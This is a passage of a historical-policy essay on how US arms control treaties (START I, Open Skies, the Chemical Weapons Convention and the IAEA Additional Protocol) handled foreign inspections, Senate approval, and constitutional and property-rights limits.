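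Without inspectors, American intelligence could not confirm how many warheads a Soviet missile carried. In September 1990 the Soviets declared that all their deployed SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried only three warheads each. The director of Central Intelligence admitted to the Senate that his analysts could not tell whether this was true.

### Where Washington preferred less inspection

The largest gap concerned mobile missiles in storage rather than on launchers. The Senate Intelligence Committee called the government's ability to monitor them "questionable". American negotiators had wanted to station inspectors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, to account for every motor that might go into a hidden missile. Moscow refused, and Washington eventually dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on American B-1 and B-2 bombers. Inspectors could monitor only the plants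 that assembled finished mobile missiles.

This was one of several sacrifices of verification for military advantage. The Bush administration insisted on leaving sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty because the United States led in that technology and the Navy wanted to stay free to use it. The administration also accepted weak checks on the number of cruise missiles each bomber carried, telling senators that for bombers it cared more about "avoiding intrusiveness and preserving operational flexibility" than about better verification. The United States had to display its heavy bombers to Soviet inspectors, except for the B-2 stealth bomber.

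START I let either side request a "special access visit" to any facility in the other's territory. This fell short of the "any time and place" inspections that Washington had proposed and abandoned in 1987, because the host could take time to prepare the site, negotiate what the visitors would see, suggest another way of settling the question, or refuse. If the Russians asked to visit a private company with no defence contracts, officials expected the visit to go ahead only if the company agreed. The treaty's suspect-site inspections were more binding but applied only to an agreed list of three sites on each side.

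START I's wider inspection system therefore followed the INF Treaty's pattern. Foreign inspectors entered more places and examined more sensitive weapons, but the American government still decided beforehand where they had a firm right to go.

### Four countries in place of one

Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1991. By the end of December the Soviet Union had broken up, and its long-range nuclear weapons were in four independent countries: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, many people feared that the breakup would leave four nuclear powers instead of one, and that someone might steal or sell the weapons.

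Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said that Russia would take over the Soviet Union's arms control obligations. The simplest solution would have been a treaty between Washington and Moscow that treated Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine merely as places where Russia kept missiles. According to the official *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, the governments considered this, but the three countries thought it would not properly recognise their independence. Making them full parties, however, might imply that they owned the weapons. Washington wanted them to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, which they could not do if they owned any.

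The five governments got round the difficulty with the Lisbon Protocol, which they signed on 23 May 1992. All four former Soviet republics became parties to START on equal terms and took over the Soviet obligations together. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty "in the shortest possible time". Ukraine had objected to a fixed date, saying it could not commit its parliament to one. In separate, legally binding letters to Bush, the three countries also promised to remove every nuclear weapon from their territory within seven years of the treaty's entry into force. They used letters because they did not want the protocol itself to treat them differently from Russia.

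For inspections, the four countries counted as a single territory. The Americans could still make ten warhead inspections a year, divided among the four as they liked. The four countries likewise had to share ten inspections a year in the United States. Four governments, instead of one, could now send inspectors to American bases, but the United States did not have to accept any more visits.

A conservative critic did raise sovereignty in this dispute, but on Ukraine's behalf. In *Arms Control*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for the Heritage Foundation, Kosminsky (1992) complained that Russia wanted inspection requests for Ukraine to go through Moscow. He said the United States should not accept this because it did not respect each new state's sovereignty. He raised no similar objection to foreign inspectors in Utah or at American submarine bases.

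### The Senate debate

Kosminsky thought the treaty was already out of date. He believed that the fall of the Soviet regime had ended the arms race and that arms control had little to do with it. By the time the Senate voted, Bush and Yeltsin had agreed to much deeper cuts, to no more than 3,500 warheads each.

He also had specific doubts about verification. In December 1991, after both sides had said they would stop encrypting test data, a missile launched from Kazakhstan transmitted encrypted data. Moscow said the promise did not apply because this was a civilian space launch. Kosminsky feared the Russians were setting a precedent for evading the rule. He also believed they were making far more rocket motors for mobile missiles than they needed. He wanted the Senate to settle these matters and then approve the treaty, "mainly because its extensive verification and monitoring provisions"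 would be useful while Russia's future was uncertain.

Other conservatives opposed the treaty outright. Senator Steve Symms of Idaho put a paper on its "Ten Main Defects" into the Congressional Record. The Record's index entry on *Arms Control* also lists a Center for Security Policy paper called "Stop 'START'" and an analysis of a supposed loophole for "retired" SS-25 missiles. Judging by these titles, the opponents were concerned about Russian weapons and loose drafting, much as they had been in 1988. The Record also reprinted an article about South Dakotans who worried that the treaty would affect their water.

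The Intelligence Committee voted unanimously to issue a report that was more critical than the administration might have liked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had assured the committee that Moscow had little military reason to cheat, but they declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter. The committee would have preferred the Chiefs to set a threshold before the intelligence agencies worked out how Moscow might cheat. The complaint was fair, because nobody can judge whether monitoring is good enough without knowing what it must detect.

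Senators attached several conditions to their approval. Jesse Helms, still the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, expected massive cheating, and one condition required the president to report to Congress on compliance with earlier treaties. Another, from Joe Biden, required the president to seek reciprocal inspections and data exchanges covering stockpiled warheads in any further agreement on strategic arms. On 30 September, the Senate rejected an amendment by Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming.

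The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) shows that senators approved START I on 1 October 1992 by 93 votes to 6. Republicans voted 38 to 5 in favour and Democrats 55 to 1. Al Gore, who was running for vice president, did not vote. Some tables instead date the final vote to 1994, when the treaty took effect.

The opposition to START I had hardly changed since the INF Treaty. Helms, Symms, Wallop and the Democrat Ernest Hollings voted against both treaties. Gordon Humphrey, the other INF opponent, had left the Senate, and his successor, Robert Smith, voted against START I. Larry Craig of Idaho cast the sixth vote against it. Both of Utah's senators again voted yes, although their state was again the place where foreign monitors could live.

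### Waiting for Ukraine

The treaty did not take effect for another two years. Russia's parliament approved it in November 1992 but refused to complete ratification until the other three former Soviet states had kept their Lisbon promises, including one to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus joined in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994.

Ukraine took longest. Its parliament approved START in November 1993 with conditions that kept the treaty from taking effect, then dropped those conditions the following February. Washington had given no new security assurances in return for the letters of 1992, but the United States, Russia and Britain gave Ukraine assurances before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994. START took effect the same day, and the parties completed their reductions in 2001.

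Inspection costs worried the poorer countries most. Ukraine had to destroy or hand over hundreds of missiles, demolish their silos and host American inspectors, so it asked Washington for money and technical help. The Pentagon planned to pay for security at American sites by moving funds and staff from other work. It had already held more than 60 practice inspections and advisory visits but could not predict what preparing for special access visits would cost. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) describes the successor treaty's verification system as cheaper and less complex than START's.

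### Good design or a weaker rival?

The Intelligence Committee was comfortable with the treaty because the threat had shrunk, which it called "critical to the Committee's general confidence" in American monitoring. The committee said the same gaps in monitoring would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. The intelligence agencies also doubted that the new states were organised enough to run a sophisticated cheating programme.

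But the Soviet collapse cannot have been necessary to win a large majority, because the Senate had approved the INF Treaty by almost the same margin in 1988, when the Soviet Union still existed. Relations had already improved a great deal under Gorbachev by then, however. The collapse also gave senators a reason to think they no longer needed START. Kosminsky replied that the treaty's inspections would let Americans watch a nuclear arsenal whose owners might change again.

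Inspection made START I worth having even to someone who thought arms control was nearly irrelevant. But the weakness of the former Soviet states seems to have mattered more to Senate approval, because it made the treaty's gaps in verification tolerable. Conservatives had attacked SALT II for leaving far too much to trust, and in 1979 they would have had a powerful argument against a president who gave up monitoring rocket-motor plants to protect his bombers.

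## Why did Republicans open American skies to foreign aircraft and later withdraw?

Under the INF Treaty and START I, Washington kept foreign inspectors out of its most secret places by leaving them off the list of sites open to inspection. The Open Skies Treaty, which George H. W. Bush's administration signed in March 1992, let foreign observation aircraft fly over any part of the United States. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, but another Republican president, Donald Trump, withdrew from it in 2020.

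### An offer that Moscow refused

President Dwight Eisenhower first proposed the flights in 1955, at a conference in Geneva. American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's countries, making it harder for either to prepare a surprise attack. There were no satellites yet, and Washington knew little about Soviet forces. Soviet leaders replied that the flights would simply legalise espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2000 report *The Open Skies Treaty*. They also believed the United States had more to gain.

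They were probably right. The Soviet Union kept secret much of the kind of military information that the United States published, so the Americans would learn much more from an aerial photograph of a Soviet airfield than the Soviets would learn from one of an American airfield. Soviet secrecy also made American planners rely on worst-case estimates, which could be useful to Moscow if its forces were weaker than the planners feared.

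Bush revived the proposal in a speech at Texas A&M University in May 1989. Both countries had satellites by then, so he had less need for aerial photographs. He was testing Mikhail Gorbachev's promises of openness, and said that Soviet agreement to the flights "would reveal their commitment to change".

When negotiations began in February 1990, Moscow still had more to hide than Washington. NATO wanted to open all territory and allow almost any sensor that did not intercept communications. The Soviets wanted to close large areas and allow only ordinary cameras. American officials had concluded that, with enough notice, they could host a flight every week without exposing anything sensitive, so they offered to accept 52 a year. The Soviets initially offered 15.

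The Soviets agreed to open their whole territory in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow. In return, they won the right to make visitors use a Soviet aircraft with Soviet sensors. NATO had asked for camera images showing details as small as 7.5 centimetres, but the two sides settled on the Soviet figure of 30 centimetres.

The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by then, so the treaty became an agreement between individual countries instead of between two alliances. The United States, Canada and more than twenty European states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

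### A day's warning and a blurred picture

Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, based roughly on its size. The quota was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. No country could make more flights than it had to accept. For the first period, only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, and they asked for four flights. The United States got eight flights over Russia and Belarus and shared one over Ukraine with Canada.

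The aircraft could carry still and video cameras, infrared scanners and radar. The treaty limited each sensor's ground resolution, the smallest gap at which two objects still look separate. The limit was 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared and three metres for radar. At 30 centimetres, an analyst could tell a tank from a truck but usually couldn't identify the model. Every sensor also had to be commercially available to all members.

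Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), a Russian plane landing at Dulles airport, outside Washington, would follow the timetable below. A flight from there could cover up to 4,900 kilometres.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 72 hours before landing | Moscow announces the visit and gives the crew's names, the type of aircraft and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. |
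| After landing | Americans inspect the plane and its sensors, which have covers that open only from outside. They can ask for a test flight. |
| At least 24 hours before the observation flight | The Russians hand over their route and altitudes. Within four hours the Americans accept the plan or propose changes, for reasons such as bad weather. The changes cannot put any place out of view. |
| During the flight | Two American monitors, an interpreter and an extra monitor for each sensor station are on board. The plane cannot circle a site or transmit its images. If it flies too low for a sensor's limit, the Americans can forbid the crew to use that sensor. |
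| Within 96 hours of landing | The Russians complete the flight. The two sides seal the film together, and the United States gets a copy. |

Other members could buy copies too, which mattered most to countries without satellites. They also knew who had taken each picture, when and where.

Once the Americans had the route, they could warn military bases and defence contractors along it. People there had at least a day to postpone a test or move a secret object indoors, where the cameras could not see it, though they could hardly hide an army division. The United States therefore relied on advance notice and the sensors' limits to protect its secrets, whereas under the INF Treaty and START I it had relied mainly on keeping inspectors out. Open Skies covered far more territory than those treaties but revealed much less about any one place.

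### Approval without a fight

Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in August 1992. The Senate gave its unanimous consent on 6 August 1993, according to the White House (1993). Bill Clinton was president by then, but Republicans did not object to an agreement that Bush had negotiated.

The main complaint was that the flights were poor value. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) concluded that the treaty would "not provide significant information gains" to the United States, which already had better satellites. Congress had provided about $94 million over two years to prepare for the flights. The committee suggested using fewer flights than the quota allowed and equipping two aircraft instead of three.

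Officials defended the treaty mainly for its benefits to other countries. Most members had no satellites, and the Americans expected to benefit indirectly if European governments could check for themselves that a neighbour was not preparing to attack.

Some senators worried that images taken by foreign crews might reach terrorists or countries without satellites. They were less concerned about Russia, which had its own satellites. But the committee thought the flights would expose little or no sensitive defence information beyond what Washington was prepared to show.

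One of the committee's worries did concern consent. The treaty's members could approve better sensors in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a joint body that worked by consensus, so the United States had a veto. But the president's officials would use that veto, and they could accept a more powerful camera without asking the Senate. Senators therefore required the president to notify them and wait 30 days before agreeing to any such change. They were guarding the Senate's role against the president, as with the Biden Condition on the INF Treaty.

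The lack of opposition is only weak evidence that conservatives would accept a real loss of sovereignty, because Open Skies did not limit any American weapon and Russia could already photograph the country from space. Still, the flights were a visible change. A German plane that made trial flights over the United States in June 1995 was the first foreign military aircraft to have unrestricted access to American airspace. A Russian plane followed on a training mission in 1997. Russia and Belarus were slow to ratify the treaty, partly because of the cost, and it did not take effect until 1 January 2002.

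### Russian restrictions

Republican critics later complained mainly that Russia was breaking the treaty and using the flights to spy. Amy Woolf, an arms control specialist at the Congressional Research Service, described the main disputes in testimony to Congress (Woolf (2019), in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*).

The first dispute was over Kaliningrad, a small, heavily militarised Russian territory separated from the rest of the country. Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometres, although the treaty allowed up to 5,500. Moscow said a Polish plane had flown back and forth over the territory in 2014 and disrupted its only international airport. Crews could still photograph most of Kaliningrad under the limit, but Russia had no right to impose it.

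The second was a dispute about borders. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border of any state that had not joined. Russia applied this rule along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it had treated as independent states since its 2008 war with Georgia. The United States regarded both as part of Georgia, a treaty member, so it considered the restriction illegal.

In September 2019 Russia also refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise. This was arguably the most serious of the three, because the treaty was largely meant to let neighbours watch such exercises.

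Washington had already retaliated by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases to Russian crews. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that it also restricted flights over the missile defence site at Fort Greely, Alaska. The Russians claimed they could observe only 2.7 percent of Alaska, while Western crews could see at least 77 percent of Kaliningrad.

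### "Russian Spies Over America"

Russia began replacing film with digital cameras in 2014. Some Pentagon and intelligence officials feared that the new cameras would make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites. The United States blocked the cameras on flights over its territory in 2018, then allowed them later that year. The digital cameras had the same 30-centimetre resolution limit as the old ones.

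In October 2019 two Republican senators, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ted Cruz of Texas, introduced a resolution calling for withdrawal from the treaty. In a statement from his Senate office, *Cotton, Cruz Introduce Resolution Calling for Withdrawal of United States* (2019), Cotton suggested renaming the treaty the "Russian Spies Over America Treaty" and complained that it "invites Russia to fly spy planes over our houses". Cruz said the treaty helped Russia watch major American cities and cost the United States millions of dollars, according to The Hill's *Cruz, Cotton*.

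Cotton wanted to spend the money on combat power instead. The two American observation planes were nearly 60 years old and often broke down. In 2017 they completed only 64 percent of their scheduled flights over Russia.

In May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. When reporters asked for evidence, Assistant Secretary Christopher Ford said he was not free to give details, and admitted that the practice was "not a violation per se". The treaty let members photograph railways, airports and factories as well as military bases, so Russia may have been acting within its terms.

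### What the treaty's defenders said

George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, joined the former defence secretary William Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn in urging Washington to stay in the treaty, according to *Future of Open Skies Remains Bleak* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, had defended the treaty in a letter to Congress in 2018 and ordered the Pentagon to modernise the American planes.

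Critics of withdrawal thought the administration was contradicting itself. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said that anyone could download commercial satellite images in seconds and that the treaty's technology was out of date. If so, Russia was probably gaining little from its flights. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that commercial satellites offered 25-centimetre images, slightly sharper than the treaty allowed. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the Navy's strategic missile programme, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added only "incremental value" to Russia's other intelligence.

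But one argument for staying partly supported the critics. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that American and allied crews had used the flights to photograph Russian railways, which are hard to capture in a single satellite pass. Presumably Russian crews could do the same over America. The United States still did well out of the exchange, since it flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over it.

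European governments shared the American concerns about Russian restrictions but did not think these justified leaving the treaty. Twelve of them called it "functioning and useful" in a joint statement. Among America's allies and partners, only Georgia called Russia's conduct a substantial breach, according to the German research institute SWP (2020). Ukraine had twice asked for special flights under the treaty, in 2014 to look for Russian troops near its border and in 2018 after Russia attacked its naval vessels. The United States could have given its allies satellite images instead, but it was reluctant to release secret images, and Russia could dismiss commercial ones as doctored.

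Russia had also begun to compromise. In February 2020 it let American, Estonian and Lithuanian observers fly more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad. The American ambassador James Gilmore called the flight "very cooperative" and said Moscow had promised to be more flexible about exercises. But Ford replied that Russia treated its legal obligations as "guidelines or options".

### The exit

The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020 and left the treaty six months later. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice. The administration did not comply, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's power to leave a treaty. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) points out that waiting would have delayed the exit into the next presidential term. Jim Risch, the Republican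 chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, supported the withdrawal.

In his announcement, Pompeo mainly accused Russia of cheating, and secondarily of spying. He also raised sovereignty, but only Georgia's and Ukraine's, objecting that Russia was using the border rule, and an Open Skies airfield in occupied Crimea, to advance claims to their territory.

Cotton's remark about planes over "our houses" comes closest to saying that foreign aircraft should not fly over America at all, but in the same sentence he complained that Russia was restricting American flights. In a statement printed in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*, Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, likewise said that America could not keep its skies open while Russia was "unwilling to reciprocate on equal terms". Pompeo and Trump said that the United States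 might reconsider if Russia complied. White House aides thought this unlikely, so the offer may not have been serious, but someone who objected to foreign aircraft on principle would have had no reason to make it.

The treaty was easy to give up because most of its benefits went to other countries. That seemed a reasonable bargain in 1993, when Russia was friendly and the flights were cheap. By 2020, Russia was hostile, the American planes needed replacing, and Trump gave less weight than his predecessors to what European allies wanted.

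Joe Biden criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), his officials cited Russia's continued violations and feared that returning would "send the wrong message". The Air Force had retired both of its Open Skies planes by early June, and on 7 June Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the treaty too.

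## How were inspections reconciled with the Constitution and private property?

Open Skies crews could photograph American factories but not enter them. Sending inspectors into a privately owned factory raises a legal problem because the Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Officials usually need a judge's warrant unless the owner consents.

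A treaty cannot override this protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) and related cases, the Supreme Court ruled that military courts could not try American civilians accompanying the armed forces abroad, even though agreements with allied governments provided for such trials. The legal scholar Louis Henkin examined the problem for arms control in *Arms Inspection and the Constitution* (1960), but the problem had little practical importance until a treaty let inspectors in. In *Arms Control Inspection*, Koplow (1988) concluded that the government could carry out many kinds of inspection, but that some would need a warrant and others would be unconstitutional in any form.

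### Consent, regulation and warrants

The simplest answer is consent, because an owner who agrees to a search gives up any Fourth Amendment objection to it. Some lawyers proposed writing that consent into federal contracts, so that a company wanting the Pentagon's business would have to accept inspectors in advance. This could work for missile makers, but not for companies that sold nothing to the government.

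Other lawyers pointed to an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, the Supreme Court held that owners of such businesses expect less privacy and that officials can sometimes inspect the premises without a warrant. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Court had refused to extend the exception to safety inspections of businesses in general. That ruling was broad, and *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978), in the Environmental Law Reporter, warned that it might hamper the enforcement of pollution laws. Lawyers disagreed about whether chemical companies fell within the exception.

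*Barlow's* also offered a solution, the administrative warrant. To get one, officials must show a judge that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as random selection, but they do not need evidence that the owner has broken the law. Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), argued that a request from a foreign government or an international agency would be the "ultimate neutral source", since neither takes orders from the American president. That is true, but a rival government might have its own reasons for choosing a particular factory, including spying.

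Carnahan, an arms control analyst, went further and argued that the Fourth Amendment would not apply to a search by foreign inspectors, provided that American officials had not instigated it and helped no more than the treaty required. He reasoned that the amendment restrains the American government, and that courts have let prosecutors use evidence that foreign police seized from Americans abroad. Koplow, whom he quotes, thought that inspectors working with American help would face the same limits as American officials. Koplow's view seems stronger, because only the American government could force an unwilling owner to admit inspectors. Despite his argument, Carnahan recommended warrants to be safe.

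### Why missile plants were the easy case

The INF Treaty and START I raised these questions in a mild form. The inspected companies made weapons for the government and already worked under its security rules. There were few such companies, and officials knew before the Senate voted which plants the Soviets could enter, so they had time to settle the details with each company.

The official history that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online calls the right to monitor a private plant "extraordinary" and says the Hercules company in Utah cooperated only after a difficult start. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that Soviet inspectors also visited a General Dynamics plant in San Diego in the treaty's first days.

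Under START I, a company with no defence contracts could expect to be able to refuse inspectors. That would not have worked for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mainly concerned private industry. Ordinary chemical companies had no missile contracts to lose by refusing, and many data centre owners would have none to lose under an AI agreement.

### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

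The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors have to visit civilian factories to check compliance, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Thionyl chloride, for example, can be used to make the nerve agent sarin, but manufacturers also use it to make pesticides, dyes and plastics.

The Technical Secretariat, the convention's international staff in The Hague, routinely inspects declared plants. It also conducts challenge inspections of any site, declared or not, at another member's request. Carnahan reported estimates that thousands of American sites might face routine inspection and that as many as 50,000 could reasonably face a challenge inspection. The INF Treaty had opened 19 American sites to inspection.

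The United States itself had asked for strong inspections. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush took an American draft of the chemical weapons convention to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The draft was best known for its "anywhere, anytime" challenge inspections, which a government would have no right to refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in August 1987, the same month the United States was retreating from similar inspections in the INF talks. American officials then had second thoughts about the chemical inspections too, and by 1991 they were proposing more protection for the country being inspected.

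The final text, which Bush's administration signed in January 1993, relies on managed access. The host government must let a challenge team inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see. It can cover equipment, remove papers and turn off computers. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

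The negotiators also addressed the Fourth Amendment problem in the treaty, which lets a government take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches when it grants access. The Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) concluded that the United States would still be complying with the treaty if an American judge refused a warrant and the inspection could not go ahead.

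### Industry says yes, conservatives object

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, supported the convention. Some of its members had policies against making chemical weapons. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American exporters could have lost sales if the Senate had rejected it.

The association did worry about trade secrets. Inspectors could come from any member country, and even the layout of a plant can be valuable to a competitor. Carnahan explained that a company might struggle to get justice if an inspector stole a secret, because the theft might be discovered only months later, when a foreign factory began using the process. By then the inspector would probably have gone home, perhaps to a government that had benefited from the theft and regarded the thief as a hero.

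Conservatives objected to the inspections much more strongly, and this time they talked openly about sovereignty. Roger Pilon of the libertarian Cato Institute told a congressional subcommittee that he shared John Yoo's view of the inspection system as an "impermissible transfer of sovereignty" to an international organisation. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* argued that only American officials could conduct searches under federal law, because the Constitution sets out how the country appoints its officers. A warrant would not fix this, since the inspectors would still be foreigners whom no American had appointed.

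On the activist right, the Eagle Forum (1997), founded by Phyllis Schlafly, put it more crudely, warning that "UN busybodies" would search businesses and even homes without warrants. Schlafly had hardly mentioned this kind of foreign authority when she attacked SALT II in 1979. The warning about warrants was misleading, because the Clinton administration had told the Senate that it would normally seek one if an owner refused. But the convention did allow challenge inspections of almost any building in the country.

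The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* complained that arms control would now "touch individual Americans". This helps explain why the convention caused much more alarm than the INF Treaty, whose inspectors had dealt with soldiers and defence contractors. The convention's inspectors also worked for an international agency rather than a rival government. Since the two changes came together, it is hard to tell which bothered conservatives more.

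### The vote and its conditions

In 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended approving the treaty with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. The administration put off a floor vote that September after Robert Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, publicly opposed the treaty as it stood. Jesse Helms, who now chaired the committee, remained opposed. Over the following months the administration negotiated a longer list of conditions with Helms and Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader.

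Senators approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Dole had endorsed it the day before. All 45 Democrats voted yes, while Republicans split 29 to 26 in favour. Lott voted yes, and Helms voted no even though he had submitted the resolution of approval.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions. The Senate removed five others that would have prevented the president from ratifying, including one that would have made him reject inspectors from certain countries.

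Several of the conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted dealt with searches and secrets:

- **Warrants.** If an owner refused a routine inspection, the government had to get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection it had to get a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause.
- **The Constitution.** Nothing in the convention could require the United States to do what its Constitution forbids, "as interpreted by the United States".
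- **Samples.** No chemical sample from an American site could go to a foreign laboratory.
- **Trade secrets.** If an employee of the international organisation leaked an American company's secrets and caused it losses, the United States would withhold half its yearly dues until the organisation lifted the employee's immunity or otherwise satisfied the company.

The Senate required a criminal warrant for challenge inspections at both declared and undeclared sites. The Justice Department had argued that an administrative warrant would be enough at a declared plant, and that a criminal warrant might be needed only at undeclared sites.

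Other conditions protected the Senate's powers. Senators quoted Henry Cabot Lodge, a leading opponent of the League of Nations, to defend their right to attach reservations to treaties. They also reaffirmed the Biden Condition on treaty interpretation. Verification remained a weak point, and the resolution cited the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor compliance.

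Bower (2008) observes in *An Invitation to Struggle* that presidents usually have to accept a package of safeguards to get an arms treaty through the Senate. Carter was to accept higher defence spending in return for SALT II, and Clinton accepted mainly legal protections and reports to Congress in return for the chemical convention. The protections probably didn't win over the loudest critics. Heritage still thought the convention undermined the Fourth Amendment after the compromise on warrants, and 26 Republicans still voted no. But the protections gave other Republicans a respectable reason to vote yes.

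### What happens when an owner refuses

In October 1998, the Republican-controlled Congress passed a law to carry out the convention. The law ruled out one approach lawyers had suggested by forbidding the government to make contractors give up any constitutional right for the convention's sake. Owners can refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason".

Suppose that the Technical Secretariat selects a pesticide plant for a routine inspection and the owner says no. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspection would go like this:

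1. The government sends the owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the Secretariat, or as soon as possible afterwards. The notice explains how the Secretariat chose the plant and names the inspectors.
2. After the refusal, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It has to show, among other things, that the convention covers the plant, that the Secretariat followed the proper selection procedure and that the visit would not exceed the yearly limits.
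3. If the application meets these tests, the judge has to issue the warrant promptly.
4. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not come, which reassures owners that the visit is not a hunt for other offences.
5. The inspectors can examine equipment and records relevant to the convention. Unless the convention requires it, they may not look at finances, prices, research, patents or personnel files.
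6. If they need a chemical sample, the owner decides who takes it, and any laboratory analysis happens in the United States.

A company that loses a trade secret can sue the federal government for compensation, so it does not have to pursue an inspector who has left the country. Once the company presents a basic case that an inspector took or disclosed the secret, the government has to disprove it. The law also imposes at least ten years of sanctions on an inspector whose conduct causes the government to lose such a case, and on foreign companies that knowingly helped to obtain the secret.

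The broadest protection is a single sentence that lets the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention contains no such general veto. Managed access requires a government to find another way to answer the inspectors' question, but a president using this power could refuse without offering an alternative.

### A nuclear agency's inspectors

The next agreement, the Additional Protocol, included a right of refusal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, part of it close to sites the agency was inspecting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access in each country that accepts it.

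As a recognised nuclear power, the United States did not have to accept the protocol. It signed a version in 1998, and George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in 2002. The Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by the Republican Richard Lugar, backed it by 19 votes to 0. On 31 March 2004 the Republican-controlled Senate gave it what the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004) called "overwhelming approval".

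The protocol requires the United States to tell the agency about civilian activities such as uranium holdings, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, certain research, and nuclear exports. Inspectors can ask to visit declared sites and, in some circumstances, undeclared ones. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the American version contains every word of the agency's model text but adds two protections.

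The national security exclusion is the more important safeguard. It lets the United States leave out any activity, place or information of "direct national security significance", and the department whose secrets are at stake decides. The United States does not have to give reasons, and the agency has no right to challenge the refusal. In 2002 an American ambassador told the agency to expect "full and repeated use" of these rights. Mark Esper, a Pentagon official, told the committee that the United States could turn inspectors away "anytime, anyplace", almost the same words hawks had once used to demand access to Soviet sites.

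The other addition is a stronger form of managed access. Any country with an Additional Protocol can cover equipment, close doors or turn off computers to protect commercial secrets and dangerous nuclear knowledge. At sites connected with national security, the United States can also remove sensitive papers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Senators also added protections. The president had to certify that officials would assess the vulnerability of any sensitive site they planned to declare, and Congress kept a fast procedure for blocking additions to the list. For commercial sites, the government planned to build on its experience with the chemical convention. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, told senators that the largest chemical trade group had praised its approach, which suggests that inspections had gone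 better than critics predicted.

### Do the exemptions make the treaties hollow?

If a government can refuse any inspection that matters, its promise to accept inspectors seems to mean little. A Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association that American ratification of the Additional Protocol would mainly set a good example. Susan Burk of the State Department similarly said that inspections in the United States served a "political purpose", according to Arms Control Today. Since 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspected American sites only at Washington's request, to document nuclear material that the military no longer needed.

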